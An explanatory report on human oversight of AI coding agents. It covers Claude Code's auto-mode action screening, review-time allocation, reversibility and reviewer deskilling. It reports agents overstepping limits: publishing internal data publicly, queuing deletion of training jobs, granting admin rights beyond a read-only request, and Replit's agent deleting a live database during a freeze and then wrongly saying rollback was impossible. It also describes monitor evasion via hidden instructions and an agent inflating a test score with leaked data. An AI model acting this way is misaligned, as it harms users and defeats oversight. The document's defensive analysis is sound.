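Fixed rules avoid this problem. Amazon Web Services' guidance, *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, lets agents read data freely, requires one reviewer for low-risk changes, and sets stricter requirements for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. It advises against having a language model classify actions if it has read the same untrusted material as the agent, because hidden instructions could make the model treat a dangerous request as harmless. *Think Before You Act* (2026) keeps the list of irreversible actions but replaces the other two conditions, so that the agent also stops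 when a rule forbids the action or when it can't tell whether the action is allowed.

### How Claude Code screens actions

Claude Code, a widely used product, applies such a rule in its auto mode. Reading and searching files needs no check, because it changes nothing. Editing files inside the project needs none either, because programmers can review the edits through version control, which stores earlier versions. A separate model checks everything else, including shell commands and web requests.

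Anthropic gives this model only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't argue that a deletion is safe. It also removes the results of the calls, because they might contain hidden instructions. But this leaves out some useful facts. If the agent cancels "job abc123", the model can't check whether the agent looked that name up or invented it.

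More than twenty default rules block actions such as destroying data or sending it outside, weakening security, using code or passwords the agent has no reason to trust, and changing systems that other people share. The model assesses what a command would do as well as its wording, so an agent can't avoid the check by putting a deletion inside a script.

When auto mode blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user to approve each action. If no user is present, it stops.

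Anthropic describes three incidents that auto mode prevented inside the company:

- An upload to an internal drive failed, and the agent tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site.
- In a long session, the agent tried to stop processes across about two thousand groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs.
- An employee asked for read-only access to billing, and the agent chose a role with full administrative control.

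Anthropic picked these examples, so they aren't evidence of how often such things happen. But they show why a list of irreversible actions isn't enough. Publishing the report clearly belongs on the list, and so does destroying the training jobs if nobody saved their progress. Granting the administrative role probably doesn't, since somebody could revoke it in a minute, but that wouldn't undo what its holder had done in the meantime.

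Auto mode also doesn't reserve irreversible actions for people. It may allow a deletion if it classifies the action as authorised by the user. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who tells the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

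A company that wants a person to decide on the deletion therefore has to arrange this separately. Auto mode allows "hard deny" rules, which block an action even if a user asks for it. If such a rule covered deleting the old database, an engineer would have to run the deletion personally or leave auto mode.

### The same command in a different place

A command's name often doesn't show what it will destroy. "git reset --hard" returns a programmer's files to their last saved version, which is harmless if the programmer has saved everything but otherwise erases the unsaved work. Similarly, sending code to a repository is routine if the repository is the team's private one, but leaks the code if it is public. Auto mode now checks for unsaved changes and looks up the destination before it decides on such commands. When Anthropic gave the model more of this context, its miss rate on a set of artificial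 attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

A permission that names only a command can cover both uses that can be undone and uses that can't. In June 2026, 43% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had a standing rule that allowed anything run through an interpreter such as Python, which in practice permits almost any command. AWS recommends limiting standing permissions to a specific command and resource, and either excluding high-risk operations or making people reconfirm them at intervals. For the migration, a sensible permission would let the agent delete tables only in the test database.

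In July 2025, an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin. Fortune (2025) reports that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes and had told the agent not to proceed without human approval. The agent evidently still had access to the database, so the freeze worked only as long as the agent obeyed it.

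The deletion was reversible, but Lemkin didn't know that at first. The agent told him a rollback wouldn't work, but he later recovered the data himself. The Stack, a technology news site, points out that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that included database changes. A user who believes the data is gone may make things worse, for instance by building a new database over the old one.

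Replit's chief executive said the agent had deleted live data while working in development. The company responded by automatically separating development databases from live ones, improving its rollbacks and starting work on a mode that lets users plan with the agent without risking their code. Separating the databases is probably the most valuable of these changes, because the same command then destroys only test data, whether or not anybody reviews it.

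### Small steps that add up

As the invoice example showed, permitted steps can together produce a forbidden result. *The Controllability Trap* (2026), a proposal for governing military agents, addresses a simpler form of this problem with an "irreversibility budget". Each action gets a score from 0 (such as reading a database) to 1 (such as authorising the release of a weapon). The agent keeps a running total, and when the total reaches a limit set by a commander, the agent must stop until a person renews its authority.

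A budget for the total score could help with the emails. Suppose the agent writes to 10,000 customers in 200 batches of 50, and each batch looks too small to need approval. If each batch scores 0.005 and the budget is 0.1, the agent would have to stop after 20 batches, when 1,000 customers had received the message.

However, a sum of scores can't show that a combination of actions is harmful. An agent might create a public link to an empty folder and later save the customer list in that folder. Both actions are easy to undo and would score close to 0, but together they publish the list. Scores for single actions can't show where data end up, so somebody has to check.

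### Choices made long before the last step

In the migration, the agent could easily have corrected the wrongly matched marketing field at step 12, but the mistake cannot be undone once the emails go out.

*What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models can find such choices in the record of an agent's work. One part of the benchmark uses 100 real programming sessions in which a user later objected to one of the agent's decisions, such as deleting saved data while tidying up. Eight models received each record, cut off before the objection, and were asked which decision the user most needed to confirm.

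The models' answers scored only 0.26 to 0.51 out of 1 for agreement with the reference answer, although the models were told that every record contained such a decision. Longer records were harder. On average, three of the models found at least one correct piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest third of the records, but in only 42% of the longest third. A 27-hour job could easily produce a longer record than most of these.

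Sun and colleagues also wrote a program that groups each request with the actions and replies that followed it. This improved most results, but false alarms remained a problem. They tested three models on 50 sessions with a decision worth reporting and 50 without:

| Model | Found, raw record | False alarms, raw record | Found, grouped record | False alarms, grouped record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
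| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | 88% | 94% | 84% |
| Kimi K3 | 50% | 40% | 58% | 30% |
| GLM-5.3 | 46% | 36% | 54% | 16% |

GPT-5.6 Luna raised an alarm for almost every session, whether or not it contained such a decision. GLM-5.3 did best with the grouped record, but if only 50 sessions in 1,000 contained such a decision, it would find 27 of them and raise 152 false alarms, so about one alarm in seven would be real. A reviewer could use these alarms to decide where to look first, but the absence of an alarm wouldn't prove that a session contained no such decision.

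One case study by Sun and colleagues shows how a hidden choice can mislead the person who approves the result. An agent had to improve a program that sorts items into categories. It delivered a version that got 90 of 120 test items right, compared with 86 for the original. But the agent had used 80 extra training examples, 8 of which were altered copies of test items. A manager who saw only the final scores would have had good reason to approve the new version. When the same agent worked with a review procedure that made it trace where the examples came from, it found the problem and kept the original program. Sun and colleagues ran the agent only once with the procedure and once without it, so the procedure might not always work.

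### Approving the plan or the last step

When a reviewer approves the plan, every choice is still easy to change, but the plan for the migration probably only includes an instruction to "match the old fields to the new ones". The agent discovers the ambiguous marketing field only when it opens the database. Approval at the last step comes too late, because by then the agent has made the choice and taken 88 more steps, which make the choice harder to find.

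The company therefore needs a checkpoint in between, when the agent has to guess about something that will matter later. If the agent matches 200 fields and is unsure about six, an engineer could settle those in a few minutes before the agent copies any records. The agent may be confident but wrong about a seventh, so the company could also require a person to confirm certain fields, such as marketing consent, however sure the agent is.

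In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers wanted the agent to check in before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code, and 57% wanted it to pause when instructions were ambiguous. Developers who had stepped in because an agent changed more than they had asked were more likely to want a check-in when it departed from the plan (59% against 34%). Wu and colleagues suggest that agents confirm the goal and scope before they start, instead of only asking about individual actions later.

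Approval at the last step is still needed, because agents stray from their plans. But the approval request should include more than the final action. For the emails, the engineer needs to see the six doubtful fields, who decided each one, and anything the agent did differently from the plan. The company should compile as much of this as it can from the database's records, since Sun's results suggest that neither the agent nor a second model will reliably report every choice that matters.

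### Making the steps reversible

A company can also reduce the number of steps that need human review by making more of them reversible. Software engineers have long used the saga pattern, in which each step has a compensating action that cancels its effect. If a step fails, the system runs the compensating actions for the earlier steps in reverse order. *POLAR* describes two systems that do this for agents. SagaLLM has a language model write the compensating actions when it sets up the work, and STRATUS has an "undo agent" that records what has happened and can reverse it.

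This suits much of the migration. The agent can delete a bad batch, restore a record's earlier values or reconnect the order system to the old database. But a compensating action can also go wrong, and one written by a model may also fail to account for the program that the original step damaged.

Recovery also has to work in practice. Waghmare and Sufi tried it with files, databases, web browsers and the version-control program Git. Whether they could restore the earlier state depended on what the system had saved beforehand, what had changed since and which recovery method they used. Restoring Monday's backup of customer records on Friday, for example, will wipe out four days of changes unless somebody merges the two versions. The agent also mustn't have a password that can delete the backups, or a single mistake could destroy both the records and their backups.

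When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more freedom, 66% of the answers mentioned reliability and only 19% mentioned the ability to limit or undo damage. *When Agents Act Unwatched* found that only 2 of 63 papers and other documents about agents clearly described recovery, while 40 clearly described how agents use tools. Many systems may have undocumented recovery features, but a company shouldn't assume they exist.

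Drafts and delays are simpler. An agent can prepare a payment without releasing it. But locking the old database for three months reveals only the programs that try to use it during that time, so a lock from April to June would miss a program that runs every January. A delay also defeats the purpose of deleting data at a customer's request, because the company still has the records as long as somebody can restore them.

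Designing actions to be reversible stops working once their effects are outside the company's control. The company can change a leaked password, but nobody can make a stranger delete the leaked copy. Recovering a bank transfer may require the recipient's cooperation. *When Agents Act Unwatched* gives the example of an agent that cancels another passenger's flight. Rebooking may not restore the same seat or get that passenger to their destination on time.

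Staged release limits such damage but cannot undo it, and it may not reveal the fault. Suppose 2% of the 10,000 customers had refused marketing mail and one in ten of them would complain if emailed. A trial batch of 50 would contain about one wrongly included customer, and the chance of any complaint would be about 10%. Comparing the full list of recipients with the refusals in the old database would find all 200. The engineer should therefore make that comparison, and settle who will receive the emails, before anyone deletes the old database.

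## How should limited reviewing time be divided among decisions?

In the migration example, the engineer spends 50 minutes on the deletion and 50 on the emails. That even split was a guess, but there is a standard way to check it. For each step i, the company needs the chance p that the step is faulty, the loss L if a faulty step goes through, and a curve D(t) giving the detection rate after t minutes of review. The engineer then picks the times that avert the largest expected loss:

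$$\max_{t_1,\dots,t_n}\ \sum_i p_i L_i D_i(t_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i t_i = T,\quad t_i \ge 0$$

Suppose the last minute spent on the deletion averts a loss of 2 and the last minute spent on the emails averts 3. Moving a minute from the deletion to the emails then gains about 1, and the engineer should keep moving minutes until the two are equal. In symbols, every step that gets any time must satisfy

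$$p_i L_i D_i'(t_i) = \lambda$$

A step gets no review time if even the first moment of review would avert loss at a rate below λ. λ is also the value of an extra minute of the engineer's time, measured by the loss it would avert.

Koopman (1953), in *The Optimum Distribution of Effort*, gave a simple mathematical solution for dividing limited effort between two related tasks. The same mathematics can be used to decide how long a search party should look in each area. de Guenin (1961), in *Optimum Distribution of Effort*, extended the solution from one particular detection curve to any curve. If each extra minute on a step helps less than the one before, the company can simply assign minutes one at a time, always to the step where the next minute prevents the most harm. *A General Algorithm for the Optimal Distribution of Effort* builds on this technique. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) applies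 the idea to AI agents and points out that a code reviewer who rechecks a reliable module has less time for a fragile one.

### The migration in numbers

The following figures are invented to illustrate the rule. Each of the 98 routine steps has a 2% chance of a fault, which would cause a loss of 1. The two irreversible steps, the deletion and the emails, each have a 5% chance of a fault, which would cause a loss of 500. Without review, the expected loss is 98 × 0.02 × 1 + 2 × 0.05 × 500, or about 52, and the irreversible steps account for 50 of it.

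The detection curve is

$$D(t) = 0.9\,(1 - e^{-t/k})$$

so one fault in ten escapes however long the engineer looks. The engineer finds 57% of faults after k minutes and 86% after three times as long. A routine step has a k of 1 minute, and an irreversible one has a k of 10.

| Division of the 100 minutes | Loss averted, routine steps | Loss averted, irreversible steps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
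| 1 minute on every step | 1.12 | 4.28 | 5.40 |
| 50 minutes on each irreversible step | 0 | 44.70 | 44.70 |
| 48.6 minutes on each irreversible step, 1.7 seconds on each routine one | 0.05 | 44.65 | 44.70 |

The last row shows the exact optimum. Nobody can review anything in 1.7 seconds, so splitting the time evenly between the two irreversible steps is in practice as good as the optimum, and it averts about eight times as much as spending one minute on each step.

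Automated screening contributes surprisingly little here. A program that stops nine in ten of the routine faults averts another 1.8. Nearly all of the improvement comes from moving the engineer's time, and the company would get it even if nobody checked the routine steps at all. (This depends on a faulty routine step costing only 1, which is a doubtful assumption.)

With this detection curve, the best time for a reviewed step is

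$$t_i = k_i \ln\!\left(\frac{0.9\,p_i L_i}{k_i \lambda}\right)$$

Because of the logarithm, higher stakes justify more time, but not proportionally more. If a wrong deletion cost 5,000 and wrong emails still cost 500, the engineer should spend about 62 minutes on the deletion and 38 on the emails. The company can therefore misjudge the losses badly and still divide the time fairly well.

The formula also shows when to stop reviewing. Together, the last ten minutes of each review avert only 0.5 units of loss. If one unit of loss is $20 and the engineer's time costs $1 a minute, the engineer should stop after 38 minutes on each step. By then the reviews have averted 44.0 of the possible 45 units, and the remaining 24 minutes are better spent on something else.

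### When the estimates are wrong

Suppose someone has mistakenly labelled the email step as routine. The company's best plan based on that label is to spend 53 minutes on the deletion and 28 seconds on each of the other 99 steps. This averts an expected loss of about 24 instead of 45, which removes roughly half of the gain over equal time. The 28 seconds spent on the emails avert only 1 of an expected loss of 25. Rastogi and colleagues recommend keeping a minimum review time even when an AI is confident, in case it is wrong. That is sensible when a fault is quick to spot, but half a minute is too little for a step that takes ten minutes to understand.

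In another variation, the labels are right, but the engineer reviews the two steps without knowing anything about the first 98. If this raises k from 10 to 60 minutes, spending 50 minutes on each step averts only about 25. Doubling the engineer's total time to 200 minutes would raise that to 36.5, but an engineer who knows the work averts 44.7 in 100 minutes. A company with an unprepared reviewer should therefore consider improving the reviewer's preparation before funding longer reviews.

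The chance of a fault is also hard to estimate from an agent's average accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

A company can instead learn where review is useful as it goes along. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) presents a method that needs no prior information about which tasks the AI does badly and uses the result of each human check to decide where the next ones should go. It matched the accuracy of an equal division with up to 22.7% fewer human checks in one comparison and up to 4.5% fewer in another. These savings are modest compared with the eightfold gain in the migration, probably because few sets of tasks have stakes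 as unequal as 1 and 500.

### The value of waiting

The allocation formula counts the loss from a fault but doesn't cover whether the company should take the step at all. The economists Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in an article published the same year, studied that question for land. They showed that postponing an irreversible development can be worthwhile even if the development looks profitable on average.

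Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, sets out the simplest version. A landowner can develop a piece of land now or leave it and decide next year, when the owner will know what each choice is worth. Development now settles the matter for both years. Let X be next year's benefit from developed land and Y the benefit from preserved land, both uncertain today. For an owner who has left the land alone, the value of learning before deciding is

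$$E[\max(X, Y)] - \max(E[X],\, E[Y]) \ \ge\ 0$$

An owner who gets the information before deciding can pick the better use in every case, rather than the use that is better on average. The gain can't be negative, because the owner can ignore the information. It also doesn't depend on the owner disliking risk.

Suppose an agent's step has a 90% chance of being right, and gains a company 10 if it is right but loses it 200 if it is wrong. Acting without review is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 200 = −11 on average. A review costs 2, catches 80% of wrong steps and, optimistically, never rejects a right one, so reviewing first is worth 9 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 200 − 2 = 3. The company could also drop the step and get 0, so the review gains it 3, not the 14 suggested by comparing it with acting without review. A perfect review would be worth up to 9.

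If undoing a wrong step costs only 5, acting at once is worth 8.5 and reviewing first is worth 6.9, so the review wastes money even though it catches as many faults as before.

| Cost of a wrong step | Act at once | Review first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.5 | 6.9 | Act at once |
| 25 | 6.5 | 6.5 | Either |
| 200 | −11 | 3 | Review first |
| 400 | −31 | −1 | Don't take the step |

The bottom row is easy to overlook because a checkpoint can make a step look responsible. The possible loss in that row is so large that the company shouldn't take the step even after a review of this quality.

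Waiting is useful only if someone learns something in the meantime. The OECD makes the chance to gather new information a condition for waiting to have value, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. Locking the old database for three months meets this condition if someone records which programs fail; otherwise, the company pays for three months of storage without learning anything.

Waiting can also cost more than the information is worth. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, distinguishes the value of learning if one waits from the net value of waiting. In the example with a loss of 200, the review provides information worth 5 and costs 2. If the delay also cost the company 4 in lost business, the information would still be worth 5, but the total cost would be 6, so the company would be better off dropping the step than waiting.

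### Which questions should a person answer?

A reviewer can also divide time among the aspects of a single decision. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, call this optimal human dispatching. An AI assesses every aspect of a case, a person assesses only a few, and a statistical model combines their assessments to predict the final judgment. The problem is to choose which aspects the person should assess.

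In the simplest version of the model, the value of asking a person about aspect j is

$$R_j = \beta_j^2 \times \operatorname{Var}(H_j^{\perp})$$

The second factor is the variation in people's judgments that the AI's assessments don't predict, and β measures how strongly that variation affects the final judgment. If an AI always scores clarity one point too high, the model can subtract the point, so the AI needs no human help with clarity. But if the AI gives every paper nearly the same score for originality, a person can add a lot, as long as originality matters to the outcome.

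Tan and colleagues tested the method on 3,408 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine learning conference, in 2019 and 2021. They split peer review into ten aspects, such as evidence, originality and clarity, and predicted each paper's average reviewer score on a scale from 1 to 10. With OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, the average error was about 0.70 points with only the AI's assessments and 0.48 with human judgments on all ten aspects. The error was also 0.48 with the AI's assessments plus three well-chosen human judgments.

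The choice of aspects made a large difference. Across the models tested, choosing two or three at random raised the error by 0.08 to 0.17 points. When people judged two aspects, choosing those where the AI seemed most likely to disagree with them was 0.08 to 0.14 points worse than the best rule. Companies that send people the cases where they expect them to disagree with the AI may have the same problem, since some disagreements don't affect the outcome.

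But the formula did no better than a fixed list. When it could select three aspects, it selected evidence, originality and significance for every paper, so always asking about those three worked just as well. A version that selected different aspects for different papers did slightly worse. A company that runs many similar migrations may therefore need only a short fixed list of questions, although it might have to analyse past migrations to find the right ones.

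Tan and colleagues used an AI model to extract the human judgments from existing reviews. The scores to be predicted came from the same reviews, so the results are probably too favourable. When they took the judgments from one reviewer and predicted the average score of the others, three aspects still provided 89% to 95% of the improvement that all ten did. They don't claim that a shorter form would save reviewers time, because a reviewer has to read most of the paper whether the form has three questions or ten.

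The formula never assigned ethics to a human reviewer. Fewer than 4% of the reviews mentioned ethics, so it explained almost none of the variation in scores. Irreversible disasters are similar in that they are absent from nearly all the records but very important when they happen. Tan and colleagues recommend that people always assess such aspects, regardless of the formula's output, and also review a random sample of cases in full. In the migration, fully reviewing a few randomly chosen routine steps would give the company some chance of finding a mislabelled one.

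### Start-up time, queues and fatigue

The migration example assumes that the first minute of a review is the most productive. That assumption fails when an engineer has to read for 20 minutes before they can spot anything. *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues* (Srivastava, Carli and colleagues, 2010) studies operators who watch camera feeds and whose accuracy stays low until a critical time, then rises quickly. If the tasks are identical, the best policy is to give some of them equal time and the rest none.

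Suppose 100 minutes are available to review five equally important decisions. Each review needs 20 minutes of reading before it can catch any faults, and after that detection follows the curve for irreversible steps. Reviewing all five for 20 minutes each would catch nothing. Reviewing three for 33 minutes each would catch 66% of the faults in those three, or 40% of all faults. If the actions are irreversible, however, the two unreviewed steps should wait until somebody has time to review them, an option the camera model doesn't include.

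Delaying a decision holds up any work that depends on it. Srivastava and colleagues also derived a rule for queues, under which the operator stops when another minute on the current task is worth less than the delay it causes to every task still waiting. With the migration's figures and a delay cost of $1 a minute for each waiting decision, an engineer should spend 38 minutes on a deletion if nothing else is waiting, 22 if there are five decisions in the queue (including the current one), and 8 if there are twenty. If a company's reviews are getting shorter, it may have too few reviewers.

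The formula also ignores reviewer fatigue. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action in the first 25 requests and then becomes 2 percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to 20%. The reviewer missed 57% of the dangerous actions when deciding on all 125 actions, while 42% got through when a screening program sent the reviewer only 64% of the actions. Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. The 64%, which was the best share to send in the simulation, is also far above the two steps in 100 of the migration, because the test set consisted mostly of difficult actions that the program sorted badly.

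*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) used a more elaborate curve, on which reviewers improve as they warm up and then tire. The researchers trained a program to consider the reviewer's workload when deciding which images to pass on, and it was more accurate than programs that assumed the reviewer's accuracy was constant. These reviewers were simulated too, but the paper cites a real radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in one day, when a typical load is 50. If the deletion comes up at the end of a long day, the engineer could leave it until morning.

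### Needless refusals and linked faults

Reviewers also refuse harmless steps, and the formula ignores the resulting loss. Suppose the engineer wrongly refuses 10% of harmless steps. Spending one minute reviewing a routine step averts an expected loss of about 0.011, so the review does more harm than good if a needless refusal causes a loss of more than about 0.12, or 12% of the loss from a faulty step. Reviewing the deletion does more harm than good only if a needless refusal causes a loss of more than about 235, nearly half the loss from a wrong deletion. Needless refusals are therefore a much stronger argument against reviewing routine steps than against reviewing irreversible ones.

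Most seriously, the formula ignores how steps affect one another and just adds them up. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* distinguishes several such effects. In contamination, the agent keeps a faulty result and uses it again. In drift, its work moves away from the goal or plan. In a cascade, one error affects several later steps.

The wrongly matched marketing field at step 12 is a case of contamination. The company gave that step a loss of 1, like any other routine step, but the loss is 500 if the mistake causes emails to go to people who had refused them. With a 2% chance of a fault, the expected loss is 10. An engineer can check the match quickly (k is still 1 minute), so the best division now gives step 12 about six minutes. Those minutes reduce the expected loss by 9, while taking them from the two final reviews adds only 0.1. The first six minutes on the deletion avert only slightly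 more, about 10, yet a company that sorts steps by whether somebody can undo them would have spent no time on step 12.

In *Nonuniformity Principle in Human-AI Coworking*, Luo and Ding (2026) examine where to place a fixed number of reviews when errors build up between them. In their simplest model, the expected error of a step grows in proportion to the number of steps since the last review. Ten steps without a review then produce 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 units of error, while two stretches of five with a review between them produce 30. If every review takes the same amount of time, reviews should be spaced about evenly. But a later reviewer has more finished work to read, and if that makes later reviews take longer, the best schedule has short gaps at the start and longer ones later.

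To test this, they had an AI agent build ten web pages, each in ten stages with three reviews. Another AI model played the human reviewer and also scored the pages.

| Reviews after stages | Amount to read | Quality (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| No reviews | 0 | 4.36 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 6 | 6.21 |
| 1, 3 and 6 | 10 | 7.74 |
| 1, 4 and 9 | 14 | 7.04 |
| 2, 5 and 8 | 15 | 7.56 |
| 7, 8 and 9 | 24 | 6.58 |

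Reviews after stages 1, 3 and 6 scored slightly higher than the nearly even schedule (2, 5 and 8) and required a third less reading. But the other schedule with growing gaps (1, 4 and 9) scored lower than the nearly even one. Late reviews were clearly worse, although they required the most reading. In a second test, in which the agent wrote literature reviews for 40 research papers, all schedules with a review after stage 5 scored between 4.94 and 5.06, so timing hardly affected quality. With so few pages and no human reviewers, the experiment is only tentative evidence for early reviews.

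Work on a web page also has no irreversible last step. The best schedule in the table has no review after stage 6, so in the migration it would let the agent delete the database unsupervised. The engineer therefore needs a fixed checkpoint before each irreversible step and should place any remaining reviews early, starting with the field matching.

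## Does automating routine steps make people worse at reviewing the rest?

Engineers learn what can go wrong in a migration by doing migrations. If an agent takes over the 98 routine steps and a program checks them, the engineer who decides on the deletion will get less and less of that experience. The proposal assumes that the reviewer still understands the work when the important steps come up, but this may become less true the longer a company follows the proposal.

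### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which considers industrial plants where a computer controls the normal process and a human operator takes over when something goes wrong.

Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave operators the rest, which tend to be hard and rare. Operators need more skill than usual for these tasks because something is already wrong with the plant by the time they step in. But skills fade without use, so an experienced operator who has spent months watching a computer may no longer have the skill these tasks require.

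People also recall facts less easily when they use them less often, and they learn how a plant behaves mainly by acting on it and seeing the result. The first operators of automated plants had learned to run them by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that the plants were "riding on their skills" and that later operators wouldn't have them.

Operators also need to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge called this knowledge working storage. It consists of the operator's own predictions and decisions rather than raw instrument readings, and it takes time to build up. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process.

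Asking the operator to watch the computer doesn't solve the problem. Even highly motivated people can't stay focused for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Having them keep a log doesn't help much either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

An engineer at a checkpoint has an easier job than an operator who must take over a running plant. Bainbridge's difficult cases were processes that nobody can simply stop, such as an aircraft in flight. An agent that pauses a migration before a deletion will wait, so the engineer doesn't need to react quickly and can refuse the deletion without knowing how to finish the migration by hand.

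Knowing when to refuse still takes skill and an awareness of the present situation. Skill fades over months or years of not doing migrations, but an engineer can lack awareness of this particular migration after a single afternoon in which the agent did the work. The engineer may be able to recover that awareness within an hour by reading and asking questions, but can't rebuild lost skill that quickly.

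### Losing track within one task

Endsley's 2000 presentation *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft* divides situation awareness into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. For the emails, the engineer would have to notice that the agent had guessed how to match the marketing field, understand that some customers had refused marketing, and foresee that they would get the message anyway.

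Endsley's main example is the crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia. The highly experienced crew knew how to fly the aircraft but lost track of where it was. They wanted to fly to a beacon called Rozo and entered its map code, R, into the flight computer. In the computer's database, R stood for a different beacon near Bogotá, so the aircraft turned away from Cali. The crew noticed more than a minute later, spent several minutes working out what had happened, and turned back while still descending, apparently unaware of how close the ground was.

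*Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes an experiment on this kind of loss. Thirty students played a simulation in which they had to eliminate coloured boxes before the boxes reached the centre of the screen. Ten levels of automation divided the work differently between student and computer. In two of the four ten-minute trials, the automation stopped three times, and each time the student had to work by hand for a minute. In the other two, the researchers froze the screen at random moments and asked what the student knew about the situation.

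While the automation worked, students handled the most boxes when they decided what to do and the computer helped carry it out. But Endsley and Kaber (1999) found that people who no longer carried out the task themselves recovered less well when the automation failed. Their paper, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, seems to describe the same experiment. According to Endsley's presentation, recovery was slowest when the system let people queue tasks in advance. In one of the ten levels of automation, batch processing, people chose the tasks and the computer carried them out. If Endsley meant that level, choosing the tasks did not keep people ready to take over, and approving an agent's plan may not either.

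In 2014, researchers pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They used rank correlations, which run from −1 (more automation always went with worse results) to 1 (more automation always went with better results).

| Measure | Experiments | Correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance after people take over | 9 | −0.34 |
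| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation helped as long as it worked but hurt when it failed. The effect on awareness is the least certain result, because five experiments found a loss, four found no difference and two found an improvement. One of the clearest losses came from a 1995 experiment in which people navigated with the help of an expert system (a program that applies specialists' rules), which then failed. People with poor awareness were slower to decide after the failure.

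The harm seemed greatest when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action, which is what agents do. In experiments that included this shift, the correlation between automation and how well people performed after taking over was −0.90, but only two of those experiments seem to have measured that performance.

Most of the participants in the 18 experiments were students. Jamieson and Skraaning, who discuss the same experiments, doubt that such data can predict how people will perform with any reasonably complex system, because they think complex systems differ from simple ones in kind. The experiments also provide little evidence about loss of skill, because forty minutes of trials can show that people lose track of a task but is too short to show that they forget how to do it.

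A more basic difficulty in applying these results to the proposal is that they mostly compare automation with work that people do themselves, whereas a company that uses an agent for its migration has already handed that work over. Its remaining choice is whether an engineer or a program approves the 98 steps. Kaber and Endsley count people who only accept or reject a computer's actions as out of the loop too. An engineer who studies each step for a minute will learn something about the migration, but one who has approval fatigue and clicks without reading will learn almost nothing. If the engineer approves most steps this way, automating those approvals will reduce their awareness only slightly, because they already lost it when the agent started doing the work.

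What the engineer does in the meantime also matters. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of driving studies, found that drivers who turned to other tasks were less aware of their situation under automation than when they drove manually. An engineer who supervises three other agents during the 98 steps is in a similar position to those drivers.

Leaving one decision to the person may help a little. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) tested 12 professional pilots in a flight simulator. When a computer found and identified the target and the pilot decided whether to release the weapon, pilots responded faster in a separate monitoring task than when the computer made that decision too. This arrangement resembles a checkpoint before an irreversible action, but faster responses in another task don't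 show that the pilots made better decisions about the weapon.

### Losing skill over months

The best-known evidence on skill and AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied examinations that doctors did without AI after their centres had introduced it, and reported a risk of deskilling. The position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites the study as evidence that doctors become less vigilant and worse at recognising abnormalities.

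The study measures skill, or at least the habit of looking hard. A doctor who works without AI carries out the whole examination, so losing track of an automated task can't explain the result. But the study was observational and nobody randomly assigned the doctors to work with AI, so other changes at the centres, such as different patients or heavier workloads, could have contributed.

A reviewer needs to be able to do a migration well enough to see what is wrong with an agent's. Most of today's reviewers learned this skill before agents existed, just as Bainbridge's first operators had learned to run plants by hand. Mitchell and colleagues warn that people who use agents from the start may never acquire the basic skills. A company might not notice this for years, because its senior engineers would still be reviewing the deletions.

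Automation can make the work safer overall even if the reviewer loses skill. Suppose 5% of deletions are faulty and an engineer in full practice catches 89% of the faults. Then 0.55% of deletions go wrong. If a better agent cuts faulty deletions to 1% while the engineer's detection rate falls to 60%, only 0.4% go wrong. The loss of skill becomes dangerous if the agent improves too little to offset it, or if the agent makes fewer ordinary faults but just as many unusual ones, which are the hardest for an unpractised person to catch.

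### How much of the case concerns agents

Mitchell and colleagues go further than Bainbridge and argue that "oversight degrades the overseer." Agents produce plans, tool calls and messages faster than anyone can follow, so people start approving by habit. They then get less practice at gathering evidence and questioning what they read, so they become worse at oversight.

In their position paper, Mitchell and colleagues also describe a potential feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success and train agents on them, tired reviewers' approvals will reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim, which make careless approval more likely. The mechanism is plausible, but the paper doesn't show that it has happened.

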